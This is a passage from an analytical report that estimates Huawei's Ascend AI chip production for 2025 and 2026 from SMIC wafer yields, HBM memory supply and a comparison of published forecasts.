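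TrendForce did not specify the die size, which matters a great deal. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, put Huawei's N+3 phone processor, the Kirin 9030, at about 140 mm². If only 20 per cent of dies of that size work, D is about 1.15, and just 1 per cent of 400 mm² dies would work. Huawei's reported target of 750,000 950PRs for 2026 would then require about 87,000 wafers a month, well above even SemiAnalysis's estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity.

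The 20 per cent yield, if it is right, therefore more plausibly describes large AI dies. For a 400 mm² die, it implies a defect density (D) of about 0.4 per cm². At that density, 10,000 wafers a month would give about 1.7 million 950s a year instead of 3.9 million, and the target of 750,000 would require about 4,400 wafers a month.

### What the simple model leaves out

Defects tend to cluster, for example along a scratch. Several defects on the same die ruin only that die, so more of the others survive than the simple model predicts. Engineers often allow for this with the formula Y = (1 + A·D/α)^(−α), in which a smaller α means stronger clustering. With α = 2 and D = 0.2, the estimated yield of the 910C's dies rises from 26 to 36 per cent, and that of the 950's from 45 to 51 per cent.

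Chip designers can also sell partly working dies. An AI processor contains many copies of the same computing core, so a designer can switch off a faulty core and sell the die as a slower product. At a D of 0.2, about 35 per cent of 910C dies would have exactly one defect. If Huawei could sell all of these along with the defect-free ones, its yield would rise from 26 to 62 per cent. Some would be unusable because the defect falls on circuits that the whole die needs, but selling the others could still affect output more than clustering does.

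Other losses reduce the number of usable dies. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* explains that a die with no defects can still fail because it misses its speed or voltage target. Factories also scrap some wafers before finishing them.

### What outsiders have reported about yields

Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024) cites a Reuters report that put yields at 20 per cent for the 910C and 50 per cent for the older 910B. Three months later, according to TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025), the Financial Times reported a yield of nearly 40 per cent for Huawei's latest AI chips, double the figure from a year earlier. Huawei was aiming for 60 per cent.

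Later figures were no higher. In 2025 the Japanese securities firm Mizuho estimated about 30 per cent for the 910C, and Morgan Stanley expected 30 per cent for the 910B. That December, Bloomberg reported roughly 20 per cent for the largest dies of Cambricon, a Chinese rival of Huawei that also uses SMIC.

The table converts the Huawei figures into defect densities, assuming that each refers to a single 665 mm² die.

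| Origin | Chip | Reported yield | Implied D per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters (in Trivium China) | 910B | 50% | 0.10 |
| Reuters (in Trivium China) | 910C | 20% | 0.24 |
| Financial Times (in TrendForce) | "latest AI chips" | nearly 40% | 0.14 |
| Mizuho (in TechNode) | 910C | about 30% | 0.18 |
| Morgan Stanley (in Zafar) | 910B | 30% | 0.18 |

A D of 0.2 is therefore a reasonable assumption for the 910C, while 0.3 is more pessimistic than any of these reports. But the evidence is weak, because TechNode took Mizuho's estimate from Wccftech, and Zafar took Morgan Stanley's from an extract someone posted on social media.

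It is also unclear what the percentages measure. A 910C consists of two 910B dies, so the very different yields that Reuters reported for the two chips cannot both be yields for the same die from the same factory. Reuters' sources may have meant the share of finished 910C packages that worked. If half of all dies work and a factory pairs them without testing them first, both dies will work in only a quarter of the packages, which is close to the reported 20 per cent. The 910B figure may also include dies from TSMC, which made many 910B dies before the United States uncovered the arrangement.

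The reports also do not show steady improvement. Morgan Stanley expected a yield of 70 per cent by 2027, which would require SMIC to cut its defect density by more than two-thirds. An even more optimistic rumour put the yield of SMIC's planned 5 nm process at 60 to 70 per cent, but Wccftech's *SMIC 5nm yields between 60 and 70 percent claims tipster* also quotes another online commentator, whose source in China said the rumour was made up.

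TrendForce's *SMIC Posts Record $9.3B in 2025 Sales* (2026) reported that 7 nm yields were reducing SMIC's profit margins. This suggests that yields were still poor at the end of 2025, but no one can calculate a yield percentage from SMIC's accounts.

### Who else uses the lines

Huawei's phones need a large share of the same wafers. Huawei shipped 46.8 million phones in mainland China in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in KrASIA's *Huawei nears record revenue amid ongoing US export controls*. At a D of 0.2, a wafer provides about 340 working dies of 140 mm². If each of those phones had a processor of that size from SMIC, they would need about 11,500 wafers a month. This figure is rough because cheaper phones may use smaller chips or chips from elsewhere, while phones sold abroad and tablets would add to the total.

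This makes the dispute over SMIC's wafer numbers more important. If China makes 20,000 advanced wafers a month, the upper end of Nikkei's estimate, phones could leave about 8,500 for everything else. If SMIC makes 45,000, SemiAnalysis's figure for its capacity, phones would leave about 33,500. The higher estimate is just over twice the lower one, but it leaves about four times as many wafers for AI chips.

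Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that Ascend dies received a relatively small share of SMIC's capacity because phone processors, which have smaller dies, made better business sense. They thought this could change quickly. Oppo and Xiaomi can still get phone processors from TSMC, so China does not need SMIC to supply all its phones, and Huawei could cut its own production. Ahmad and Wagner found that Huawei used N+3's greater density to add cores and memory and kept the die almost the same size as its predecessor, so better phone processors will not necessarily free any wafers.

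Other AI chip designers want the remaining wafers, and Liang and Li counted fifteen competing chipmakers. TrendForce lists Cambricon, Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX and the chip units of Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei among the companies that rely on N+2. Cambricon aimed to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026, including up to 300,000 of its two most advanced models. If each of those 300,000 chips needs one die as large as the 910C's, making them at the reported yield of 20 per cent would take about 1,600 wafers a month.

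SMIC is running near full capacity, so it would struggle to meet all its customers' demand. According to TrendForce, restrictions on equipment and spare parts limit its expansion, and switching to Chinese tools has made its production lines less stable. For now, a chip designer can get many more wafers only if another customer gets fewer.

Analysts disagree widely about Huawei's share. Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to make 7,000 wafers a month in 2025 for AI chips, mainly Huawei's, and at best 18,000 by 2027. JP Morgan expected Huawei to get only 600,000 to 650,000 large dies from Chinese factories in 2025, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. At Morgan Stanley's figures of 78 dies per wafer and a 30 per cent yield, that many working dies would take a little over 2,000 wafers a month, less than a third of the 7,000 Morgan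 Stanley expected.

### Eight months from wafer to chip

JP Morgan's analysts estimate that SMIC needs about six months to process a wafer of Ascend dies and another two for packaging and module assembly, for a total of eight months. According to 3DTested, TSMC takes 90 to 100 days to process a 7 nm-class wafer and then 30 to 60 days to package a large chip, for a total of between four and a little over five months. Tom's Hardware compares SMIC's eight months with about three at TSMC, but the TSMC figure seems to leave out packaging.

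SMIC's repeated exposures probably explain much of the difference. But TSMC made its early 7 nm chips much faster than SMIC, also without EUV machines. 3DTested suggests that SMIC may have too few of the better scanners, or slower and less automated factories.

If a wafer takes eight months to become finished chips, the chips that Huawei finishes in 2026 come from wafers that SMIC started between May 2025 and April 2026. Suppose that SMIC started 5,000 wafers a month for Huawei throughout 2025 and 10,000 a month from January 2026. Huawei's 2026 chips would come from eight months at the lower rate and four at the higher, or 80,000 wafers. An analyst who multiplied the new rate by twelve would count 120,000 wafers and overestimate the year's output by half.

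The same problem affects estimates of memory. Epoch AI treated forecasts of Chinese memory capacity as year-end rates, and allowed five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. Together these assumptions cut its estimate of how many chips Huawei could make with Chinese memory in 2026 by three quarters.

A long cycle also slows improvements in yield. If engineers change an early step of the process in January, they may not be able to test finished dies until July.

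### Can 20,000 wafers give millions of dies a month?

Patel and colleagues wrote that SMIC would need at most 20,000 wafers a month to produce millions of Ascend dies in that time. This is impossible for the 910C's dies, because 20,000 wafers at 80 dies each would provide only 1.6 million even if every die worked. At a yield of 26 per cent, they would provide about 420,000 working dies a month.

Smaller dies bring the claim closer to being possible. The same number of wafers would hold about 2.9 million of the 950's dies, but 70 per cent would have to work to reach two million a month. At a D of 0.2, about 1.3 million would work.

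The authors probably meant millions of dies a year. At a yield of 26 per cent, 20,000 wafers a month would provide about 5.1 million 910C dies a year, enough for 2.5 million chips. This reading fits their calculation that, with unlimited memory, Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026, which would take some 10 million dies, or less than a million a month. 3DTested also reports the claim as several million chips "annually". Taken literally, "per month" would mean at least 24 million dies a year, nearly five times the 5.1 million calculated above.

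Another forecast that 3DTested attributes to SemiAnalysis is harder to explain. If SMIC gives half its advanced output to Ascend, Huawei would supposedly get over 5 million dies in the last quarter of 2026, even with a yield below 50 per cent. Half of SemiAnalysis's 60,000 wafers a month is 90,000 wafers a quarter, which hold 7.2 million 910C dies. SMIC would need a yield of 69 per cent to get 5 million working dies from them. If wafers take six months to process, SMIC would also have to start them in the spring, when it had less capacity.

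## What besides wafers sets the number of finished AI chips?

Huawei's output of AI chips in 2026 probably depends more on memory than on SMIC's wafers. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that Chinese factories could make enough processor dies for over 5 million 910Cs in 2026, but enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for at most 300,000. Huawei has partly closed this gap with dies and memory from abroad and with a new chip that apparently does not need HBM.

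### What goes into a package

A finished 910C is a package with two processor dies and eight stacks of HBM. The dies and stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer (usually silicon) that carries the wiring between them. According to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*, a stack of HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, needs more than 1,000 wires to the processor beside it, which is too many for an ordinary circuit board.

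For the 910C, the limit set by the scarcest input is:

**Finished 910Cs = smallest of (working dies ÷ 2, HBM stacks ÷ 8, interposers) × assembly yield**

Assembly yield is the share of packages that work once all the parts are in place. Epoch AI assumes 80 per cent for Huawei. That is plausible for a package with ten main parts, because if each had a 98 per cent chance of going on correctly, all ten would go on correctly 82 per cent of the time. A failed package wastes good dies and memory. According to a news report reposted on SemiWiki, joining the 910C's two dies proved difficult and contributed to shortages.

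Suppose Huawei had 2 million stacks of HBM for a year's production of 910Cs. It could fill 250,000 packages, and about 200,000 of them would work. At a defect density of 0.2 per cm², SMIC could supply the dies for those packages from about 2,000 wafers a month. Huawei would then make the same number of 910Cs whether China produced 20,000 advanced wafers a month or 45,000.

### Why HBM is hard to make

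High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of dies of DRAM, the working memory of most computers. The manufacturer stacks eight or more of them on a base die, which routes signals in and out, and connects the layers through vertical holes a few thousandths of a millimetre wide. This lets the stack deliver data much faster than ordinary DRAM, so the processor spends less time waiting.

*How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025) describes the difficulties that ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, faces in stacking memory layers into HBM. The layers are thin enough to warp, and CXMT has to bond them without gaps so that heat can escape. CXMT is reportedly adopting SK Hynix's method of heating and joining all the layers at once. SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, spent years developing a suitable filling material with a Japanese supplier. Export controls do not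 cover the bonding machines, so Zakaria expects this step to delay CXMT rather than stop it. The lack of EUV lithography machines is a more lasting obstacle for later generations of HBM.

One bad layer can spoil a stack, so small differences in the quality of each layer become large differences in the yield of whole stacks. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) put CXMT's yields for HBM3E at 20 to 30 per cent, against about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. If these are yields for eight-layer stacks, CXMT gets each layer right about 84 per cent of the time and SK Hynix about 96 per cent.

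### What CXMT could supply in 2026

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. At eight stacks per chip, 2 million stacks would supply 250,000 chips. Supplying 300,000 would take 2.4 million stacks, so they were presumably allowing for CXMT to make somewhat more than forecast. Neither figure seems to account for failed packages. With an assembly yield of 80 per cent, the range would fall to 200,000–240,000.

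CXMT has far more DRAM capacity than this, but uses little of it for HBM. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimated that at the end of 2025 CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM. They expected HBM to take about 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Ordinary memory currently earns higher margins than HBM, so CXMT has little commercial reason to switch, and their forecast assumes the Chinese government will push it to.

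The year-end rate also overstates what CXMT can contribute in 2026. If its HBM output rises steadily from 5,000 to 30,000 wafers a month, and each wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip, the chips finished that year would use about 110,000 wafers, not the 360,000 that a full year at the year-end rate would supply.

CXMT also seems to be behind schedule. Mujtaba reported in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that CXMT's HBM3, the generation before HBM3E, had slipped to the second half of 2026. In late October Reuters reported that CXMT would begin limited production of HBM3E within two months, although in tests it performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3. With a five-month delay between wafer and chip, this production will add almost nothing to Huawei's output in 2026.

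Other evidence suggests that memory is the main shortage. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese officials in trade talks asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM, but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reported that Huawei had raised the price of a 950DT card, which uses HBM, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), 20 to 50 per cent above its quote two months earlier.

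Huawei's chairman at the time, Xu Zhijun, said in September that the company could not meet demand even within China, according to SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026). Huawei also cut the planned size of its next large computing system from 15,488 chips to 4,096. Experts attributed the cut to limited production capacity and HBM supply, though smaller systems do not necessarily mean fewer chips in total.

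### Dies and memory from abroad

Foreign parts have let Huawei ship more chips than Chinese factories could have supplied. Patel and colleagues write that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls. Epoch AI says Huawei bought the wafers, worth about $500 million, through another company, Sophgo. At 21 working dies per wafer, SMIC would have needed about 138,000 wafers to make that many dies, or 11,500 a month for a year.

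The TSMC dies alone could have supplied every Ascend that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that these shipments included about 600,000 910Bs, with one die each, and 650,000 910Cs, with two. Those chips contained 1.9 million dies, and making them took about 2.4 million, because some were lost in failed packages. Huawei also used dies from SMIC, but nobody can infer from Huawei's shipments how many SMIC made.

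Huawei's stock of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was just as important. On 2 December 2024 the United States announced export controls on advanced HBM, with full compliance required by the end of the month. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung alone sent 11.4 million HBM stacks directly to China, including 7 million between the announcement and the deadline. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

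A separate calculation also supports a large stockpile. Epoch AI estimates the world's supply of HBM and how much of it the main American chip designers used. The unexplained share of supply rose to about 38 per cent in the last quarter of 2024. Some of that may come from errors in the other figures, but the timing fits a rush to buy before the controls.

The stocks will not last long. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of that year and the TSMC dies by about June 2026. Epoch AI thinks Huawei still had a good deal of foreign memory at the start of 2026 but will use it up during the year.

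### Epoch AI's estimate by source of memory

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output by counting the memory available from each source and working out which chip could use it. Its median estimate is 1.5 million chips. The last column of the table converts these chips into H100-equivalents, at about 0.8 per 910C and 0.5 per 950 of either version.

| Source of memory | Chip | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
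|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-bandwidth memory, probably from CXMT | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| **Total** | | **1,500,000** | **880,000** |

Chips with foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) make up about a third of the total and provide over two-fifths of the computing power. Those with Chinese HBM provide only about a seventh of it.

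Of the 430,000 910Cs, 280,000 come from the memory left in the stockpile. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80 per cent of the 13 million memory stacks, or 10.4 million. In late 2024 and 2025 Huawei made 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. These chips contain about 6.1 million stacks, but with an assembly yield of 80 per cent Huawei would have used 7.6 million. The remaining 2.8 million could fill 350,000 910C packages, of which 280,000 would work.

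This remainder is the difference between two much larger numbers, so small changes in the assumptions change it a lot. If Huawei received 70 per cent of the stacks instead of 80, it had enough left for only 150,000 chips. If it received 90 per cent, it had enough for 410,000.

The other 150,000 910Cs depend on an estimate of smuggling in 2025. Epoch AI took the above-normal revenue of two Samsung distributors that allegedly smuggled HBM to China and divided it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. Reuters reports that HBM can cost several times more through unofficial channels. If the distributors charged three times the assumed price, the same revenue would represent only a third as much memory, enough for 50,000 910Cs. But the method would miss any smuggling through other companies. Epoch AI calls this part of its estimate highly speculative.

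For the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese memory, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75 per cent of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, which is a tenth of CXMT's output. It also assumes that Huawei builds the 96-gigabyte version. The same memory would be enough for only 160,000 of the 144-gigabyte version. Delays at CXMT could reduce the number further, because with a five-month lag, it would have had to start the wafers by the end of July for their memory to go into chips in 2026.

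Epoch AI largely agrees with Patel and colleagues about Chinese HBM, although their results look very different. Making the 240,000 950DTs would require roughly 27 million to 34 million gigabytes from CXMT, depending on how many packages fail. The 2 million stacks in the earlier forecast hold about 32 million gigabytes, at 16 gigabytes each. Nearly all of the difference between 300,000 and 1.5 million chips therefore comes from the 950PR, the stockpile and smuggling.

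Epoch AI took the largest number in the table, 750,000 950PRs, from a report of Huawei's plans rather than from a count of memory, and judged that CXMT made enough suitable memory for them. It notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. But half of Epoch AI's total is Huawei's own target, so the match supports the estimate less than it would if the estimate were independent.

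Epoch AI expresses its uncertainty mainly by comparing Huawei with Nvidia. Its median estimate puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents, and the extremes of its confidence intervals raise that share to 6 per cent at most. Six per cent of 23 million would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than 50 per cent above the median for Huawei. If Huawei used only HBM from CXMT and XMC, Nvidia's output would be more than 20 times Huawei's throughout 2026 to 2028, even at the extremes of the intervals.

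Counting memory assumes that there are enough dies, which may not be true. With an assembly yield of 80 per cent, the 1.5 million chips would need about 2.7 million working dies for the 950s and 1.1 million for the 910Cs. SMIC could make these from about 7,700 wafers a month at a defect density of 0.2, or about 12,000 if only 20 per cent of the 950's dies worked. If SMIC makes 45,000 advanced wafers a month, it can easily spare that many. If China makes only 20,000, Huawei's phones could leave about 8,500 for all other chips, and a shortage of dies might limit output. Unused 910C dies from 2025 would ease any shortage. Epoch AI acknowledges that if dies or packaging run short first, its estimates of what Huawei can make with Chinese HBM become upper limits.

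### A chip designed around the shortage

A shortage of one part limits output only while the design requires that part. In its 950PR chip, Huawei seems to have replaced HBM with something closer to LPDDR, a cheaper, slower kind of memory that CXMT already made in large quantities. Epoch AI bases this conclusion mainly on timing and on a purported photograph of the chip. Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR in early 2026, when CXMT made very little HBM, and the memory in the photograph sits too far from the processor dies to be HBM.

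But the type of memory is uncertain. Tom's Hardware describes the new memory Huawei developed with CXMT as HBM, while Epoch AI says it may be a custom hybrid. If CXMT has to make it on the same lines as HBM, the 950PR competes with the 950DT for scarce capacity, and 750,000 is a much more ambitious target.

The 950PR and the 950DT have the same processor die, but their memory is very different:

| | 910C | 950PR | 950DT |
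|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (gigabytes) | 128 | 128 | 96 or 144 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 3.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 |

The lower bandwidth matters less for prefill, when a language model processes a user's prompt, than for decode, when it generates the answer. During prefill, the chip does many calculations for each byte it fetches from memory, so slow memory slows prefill relatively little. During decode, the model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's stored parameters again for each one.

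For example, a 950PR holding 80 gigabytes of parameters takes 50 milliseconds to read them, so it can generate at most 20 tokens a second for a single user. A 950DT takes 20 milliseconds and can generate at most 50. Operators reduce the effect of slow reads by serving many users with each one, but the 950DT is still the better chip for decode. Huawei therefore designed the 950PR for prefill and kept its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

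In 2025 Patel and colleagues judged slower memory unsuitable for leading language models or for running AI services on a large scale. They concluded that Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They seem to have underestimated how useful a chip with slower memory could be if it did only part of the work.

H100-equivalents do not reflect the redesigned chip's slower memory, because they measure only how fast a chip calculates. The 950PR makes up half of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 and about 43 per cent of their computing power, but only 31 per cent of their total memory bandwidth. Huawei's published plans through 2029 include no other chip with memory this slow, so if Huawei keeps to them, its output after 2026 will depend mainly on how much HBM it can smuggle and how much CXMT can make.

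## How far apart are the published estimates of Huawei's output?

Published estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 AI chips to Nvidia's estimate of 1 million. Figures that appeared after the year ended put it at about 800,000. Analysts agree much less about how many of the processor dies in those chips came from Chinese factories. An estimate of SMIC's capacity should help establish that number.

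### What the Commerce Department said

The figure of 200,000 comes from Jeffrey Kessler, Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security, who testified to Congress on 12 June 2025 (House of Representatives, *Bureau of Industry and Security Fiscal Year 2026 Budget*, 2025). Zafar's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* reports that Representative Bill Huizenga asked whether the Commerce Secretary's recent figure of 200,000 was the government's formal position, and whether it covered Huawei's chips or all Chinese AI chips.

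Kessler gave an estimate for Huawei only. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes him as saying that "Huawei Ascend chip production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000". He expected most or all of the chips to go to companies in China, and he warned Congress against a false sense of security. In the reported exchange, he did not say which Ascend models he meant or whether his figure included chips with TSMC dies.

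Others soon restated this more loosely. The same day, Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that Huawei would be able to make "just 200,000", without the "or below". By December the Council on Foreign Relations was writing that the department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips, which turned an upper limit on Huawei's capacity into a forecast of the whole country's output. The difference is large, because the research firm IDC later estimated that other Chinese companies shipped about 840,000 AI chips that year.

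### The other figures for 2025

In May 2025, the securities firm Mizuho forecast combined shipments of 700,000 for Huawei's 910A, 910B and 910C chips, according to TechNode. In September, Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs.

Later that month, Bloomberg published figures from people familiar with Huawei's plans, in a report that Gulf News carried as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. Huawei had told customers it could sell 200,000 910Cs by the end of the year, and it was keeping about 100,000 more for its own cloud business and possibly for state-linked projects. It expected to have up to 1 million dies for all its Ascend chips, including some already in stock.

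The following spring, IDC put Huawei's 2025 shipments at about 812,000 AI chips, according to *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei had produced 800,000.

The last column of the table converts each figure into processor dies, counting one die for a 910B and two for a 910C. Where the mix of models is unknown, the low end of the range assumes that every chip has one die, and the high end assumes that every chip has two.

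| Estimate for 2025 | Date | Chips | What it counts | Basis | Dies (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mizuho (in TechNode) | May 2025 | 700,000 | shipments, three models | analyst's forecast | 0.7–1.4 |
| Commerce Department (in Zafar) | June 2025 | 200,000 or fewer | Huawei's capacity for Ascends | government assessment, method unpublished | up to 0.4 |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | shipments, all models | own data on dies and memory | 1.46 |
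| Bloomberg (in Gulf News) | September 2025 | 300,000 | 910Cs only | people familiar with Huawei's plans | 0.6, or up to 1.0 for all models |
| Council on Foreign Relations | December 2025 | 400,000, or 800,000 in a "very aggressive" case | 910Cs | assumptions based on published figures | 0.8 or 1.6 |
| IDC (in Khaleej Times) | April 2026 | 812,000 | shipments, all models | market tracking | 0.8–1.6 |
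| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | production, all models | estimate after the event | 0.8–1.6 |

Some of these figures are for production and others for shipments, but that probably makes little difference. Bloomberg's sources described a persistent shortage, so Huawei is unlikely to have had many unsold finished chips.

### How much of the disagreement disappears

Bloomberg's 300,000 covers only 910Cs, so it isn't directly comparable with the 805,000 from Patel and colleagues. Those 910Cs would use 600,000 of Huawei's dies. If the other 400,000 went into single-die 910Bs, Huawei would have up to 700,000 chips in all, the same as Mizuho's forecast. Patel and colleagues still expected a different mix, with more than twice as many 910Cs as Bloomberg. Measured in dies, Bloomberg's estimate is 1 million and theirs is 1.46 million.

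The estimates differ more when they count only dies made in China. JP Morgan expected Huawei to get only 600,000 to 650,000 dies from Chinese factories in 2025. Patel and colleagues wrote that SMIC would produce 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. They presumably meant dies, because they also calculated that Huawei could have finished only 1.175 million chips even with unlimited memory. Morgan Stanley's wafer and yield estimates imply about 2 million working dies, though not all of them for Huawei.

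The highest of these estimates is about three times the lowest. All three could be consistent with shipments of 800,000 chips, given Huawei's stock of TSMC dies and its shortage of memory.

The same distinction might explain part of the Commerce Department's low number. If a fifth of the packages failed, JP Morgan's 600,000 to 650,000 Chinese dies would be enough for 240,000 to 260,000 working 910Cs. Kessler's ceiling of 200,000 would then be only slightly too low, if he meant 910Cs with Chinese dies. He may also have meant the 200,000 910Cs that Huawei was offering to customers. But his reported words include neither restriction, and taken literally, his ceiling was a quarter of what IDC says Huawei shipped.

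### Which forecasts held up

The forecast by Patel and colleagues was within 1 per cent of IDC's figure of 812,000, but they made it in September, when two-thirds of the year was over. Mizuho's forecast in May was 14 per cent below IDC's figure, and Nvidia's figure of 1 million was 23 per cent above it.

The Council on Foreign Relations used 400,000 chips as its main assumption, about half of IDC's figure. Its "very aggressive" case of 800,000 turned out to be nearly right, although it assumed that every chip would be a 910C. The Council described 800,000 as double the highest public estimate, but Patel and colleagues had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier.

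The mistake probably came from mixing up two years. The Council on Foreign Relations attributed to SemiAnalysis an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, which closely matches what Patel and colleagues forecast for 2026 if Huawei had only Chinese memory. They also thought memory was limiting output in 2025, but only to 805,000 chips.

None of the public figures is a factory count. IDC's is the closest, but Reuters did not report how IDC arrived at it. Epoch AI takes several of its inputs from SemiAnalysis, so its estimate of 800,000 may not independently confirm the 805,000 figure.

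It is also unclear which chips belong in the total. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.123 million "high-end" AI chips for cloud computing in 2026, 136 per cent more than in 2025. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, while IDC counted 1.65 million Chinese AI chips of all kinds. If Huawei made half of the 900,000, it shipped about 450,000 high-end chips, and the rest of the 812,000 that IDC counted for Huawei were weaker models.

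Revenue can be used as a rough check on these estimates. Huawei's AI processors brought in $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. That works out at about $9,200 a chip for 812,000 chips, $16,700 for 450,000 and $37,500 for 200,000. The 200,000 estimate is hard to believe because it implies a price close to that of Nvidia's B300, a far more powerful chip that Epoch AI prices at roughly $40,000. The revenue figure doesn't help to choose between the other two estimates.

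Huawei must know its own output. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reported that Eric Xu, the company's chairman at the time, said in autumn 2026 that Ascend chips were now outselling Nvidia's in China. But Nvidia's chief executive had already said that his company's share there had fallen to zero, so Huawei could be ahead without selling many chips.

### Plans and forecasts for 2026

The figures for 2026 differ more, largely because they cover different sets of chips. RTHK (2026) reported in March that Huawei planned 750,000 units of one model, the 950PR, while the 1.5 million from the Wall Street Journal and Epoch AI covers all models.

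| Estimate for 2026 | Date | Chips | What it counts | Basis | Dies (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 | 910Cs with Chinese memory only | forecast of memory supply | 0.5–0.6 |
| Bloomberg (in Gulf News) | September 2025 | 700,000 | 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a four-die chip | Huawei's plan | 1.6 |
| Council on Foreign Relations | December 2025 | 1 million, or 2 million in the aggressive case | half 910Cs, half 950s | assumptions | 2 or 4 |
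| US officials (in Tom's Hardware) | December 2025 | "a few million" | 910Cs that Huawei could make | government assessment | 4 or more |
| RTHK | March 2026 | 750,000 | 950PRs only | Huawei's plan, from two insiders | 1.5 |
| DIGITIMES | April 2026 | over 1.06 million | high-end chips shipped | over half of its forecast for Chinese companies | over 2.1 |
| Wall Street Journal (in Epoch AI) | 2026 | 1.5 million | shipments, all models | Huawei's expectation | 3 |
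| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | production, all models | memory supply and Huawei's 950PR plan | 3 |

Bloomberg's figure of 1.6 million counts dies, while the Wall Street Journal's 1.5 million counts chips. The plan Bloomberg reported amounts to 700,000 chips, less than half of the Journal's later number. Most of the increase comes from the 950PR, which does not appear in Bloomberg's account. Bloomberg's die count may also be slightly high. The four-die chip in the plan seems to be the 950DT, which has only two processor dies. Epoch AI thinks the other two are input-output dies. If Bloomberg's sources counted all four, the plan needed only 1.4 million processor dies.

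The lowest estimate leaves out foreign memory. The highest includes a few million 910Cs, which would need far more memory than anyone has shown Huawei has.

No figure for actual shipments in 2026 exists yet. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue for the year, which equals about 1.3 million chips at the 2025 average price. If Huawei sold 1.5 million chips for the same revenue, the average price would fall to $8,000, even though the price of the 950PR had reportedly risen by about 20 per cent. This suggests 1.5 million is a little high. But Huawei based its revenue forecast on orders it had already received, so later orders could bring the total up to 1.5 million.

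### From chips to computing power

Even a correct count can mislead, because chips differ so much in speed. Epoch AI's H100-equivalents allow for this:

**H100-equivalents = number of chips × speed of the chip ÷ speed of an H100**

Speed here means the maximum number of calculations a second on 8-bit numbers. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion and a 950 about 1,000 trillion, so a 950 counts as 0.51 of an H100. The 910C has no built-in support for 8-bit calculations, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 on 16-bit numbers. The 910C can do up to 800 trillion 16-bit calculations a second and the H100 989 trillion, so a 910C counts as 0.81 of an H100.

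Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 are about a quarter of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. But they provide as much computing power as 880,000 H100s, which is less than 4 per cent of the total for Nvidia's chips.

Huawei's growth also looks slower when measured in H100-equivalents. If a 910B is worth half a 910C, the 805,000 chips that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2025 equal about 590,000 H100s. From 2025 to 2026, the number of chips would then rise by 86 per cent but their total computing power by only about 49 per cent, because the 950 is weaker than the 910C. Bloomberg's figures for 2025 include up to 700,000 chips, but fewer of them are 910Cs, so they come to only about 400,000 H100-equivalents.

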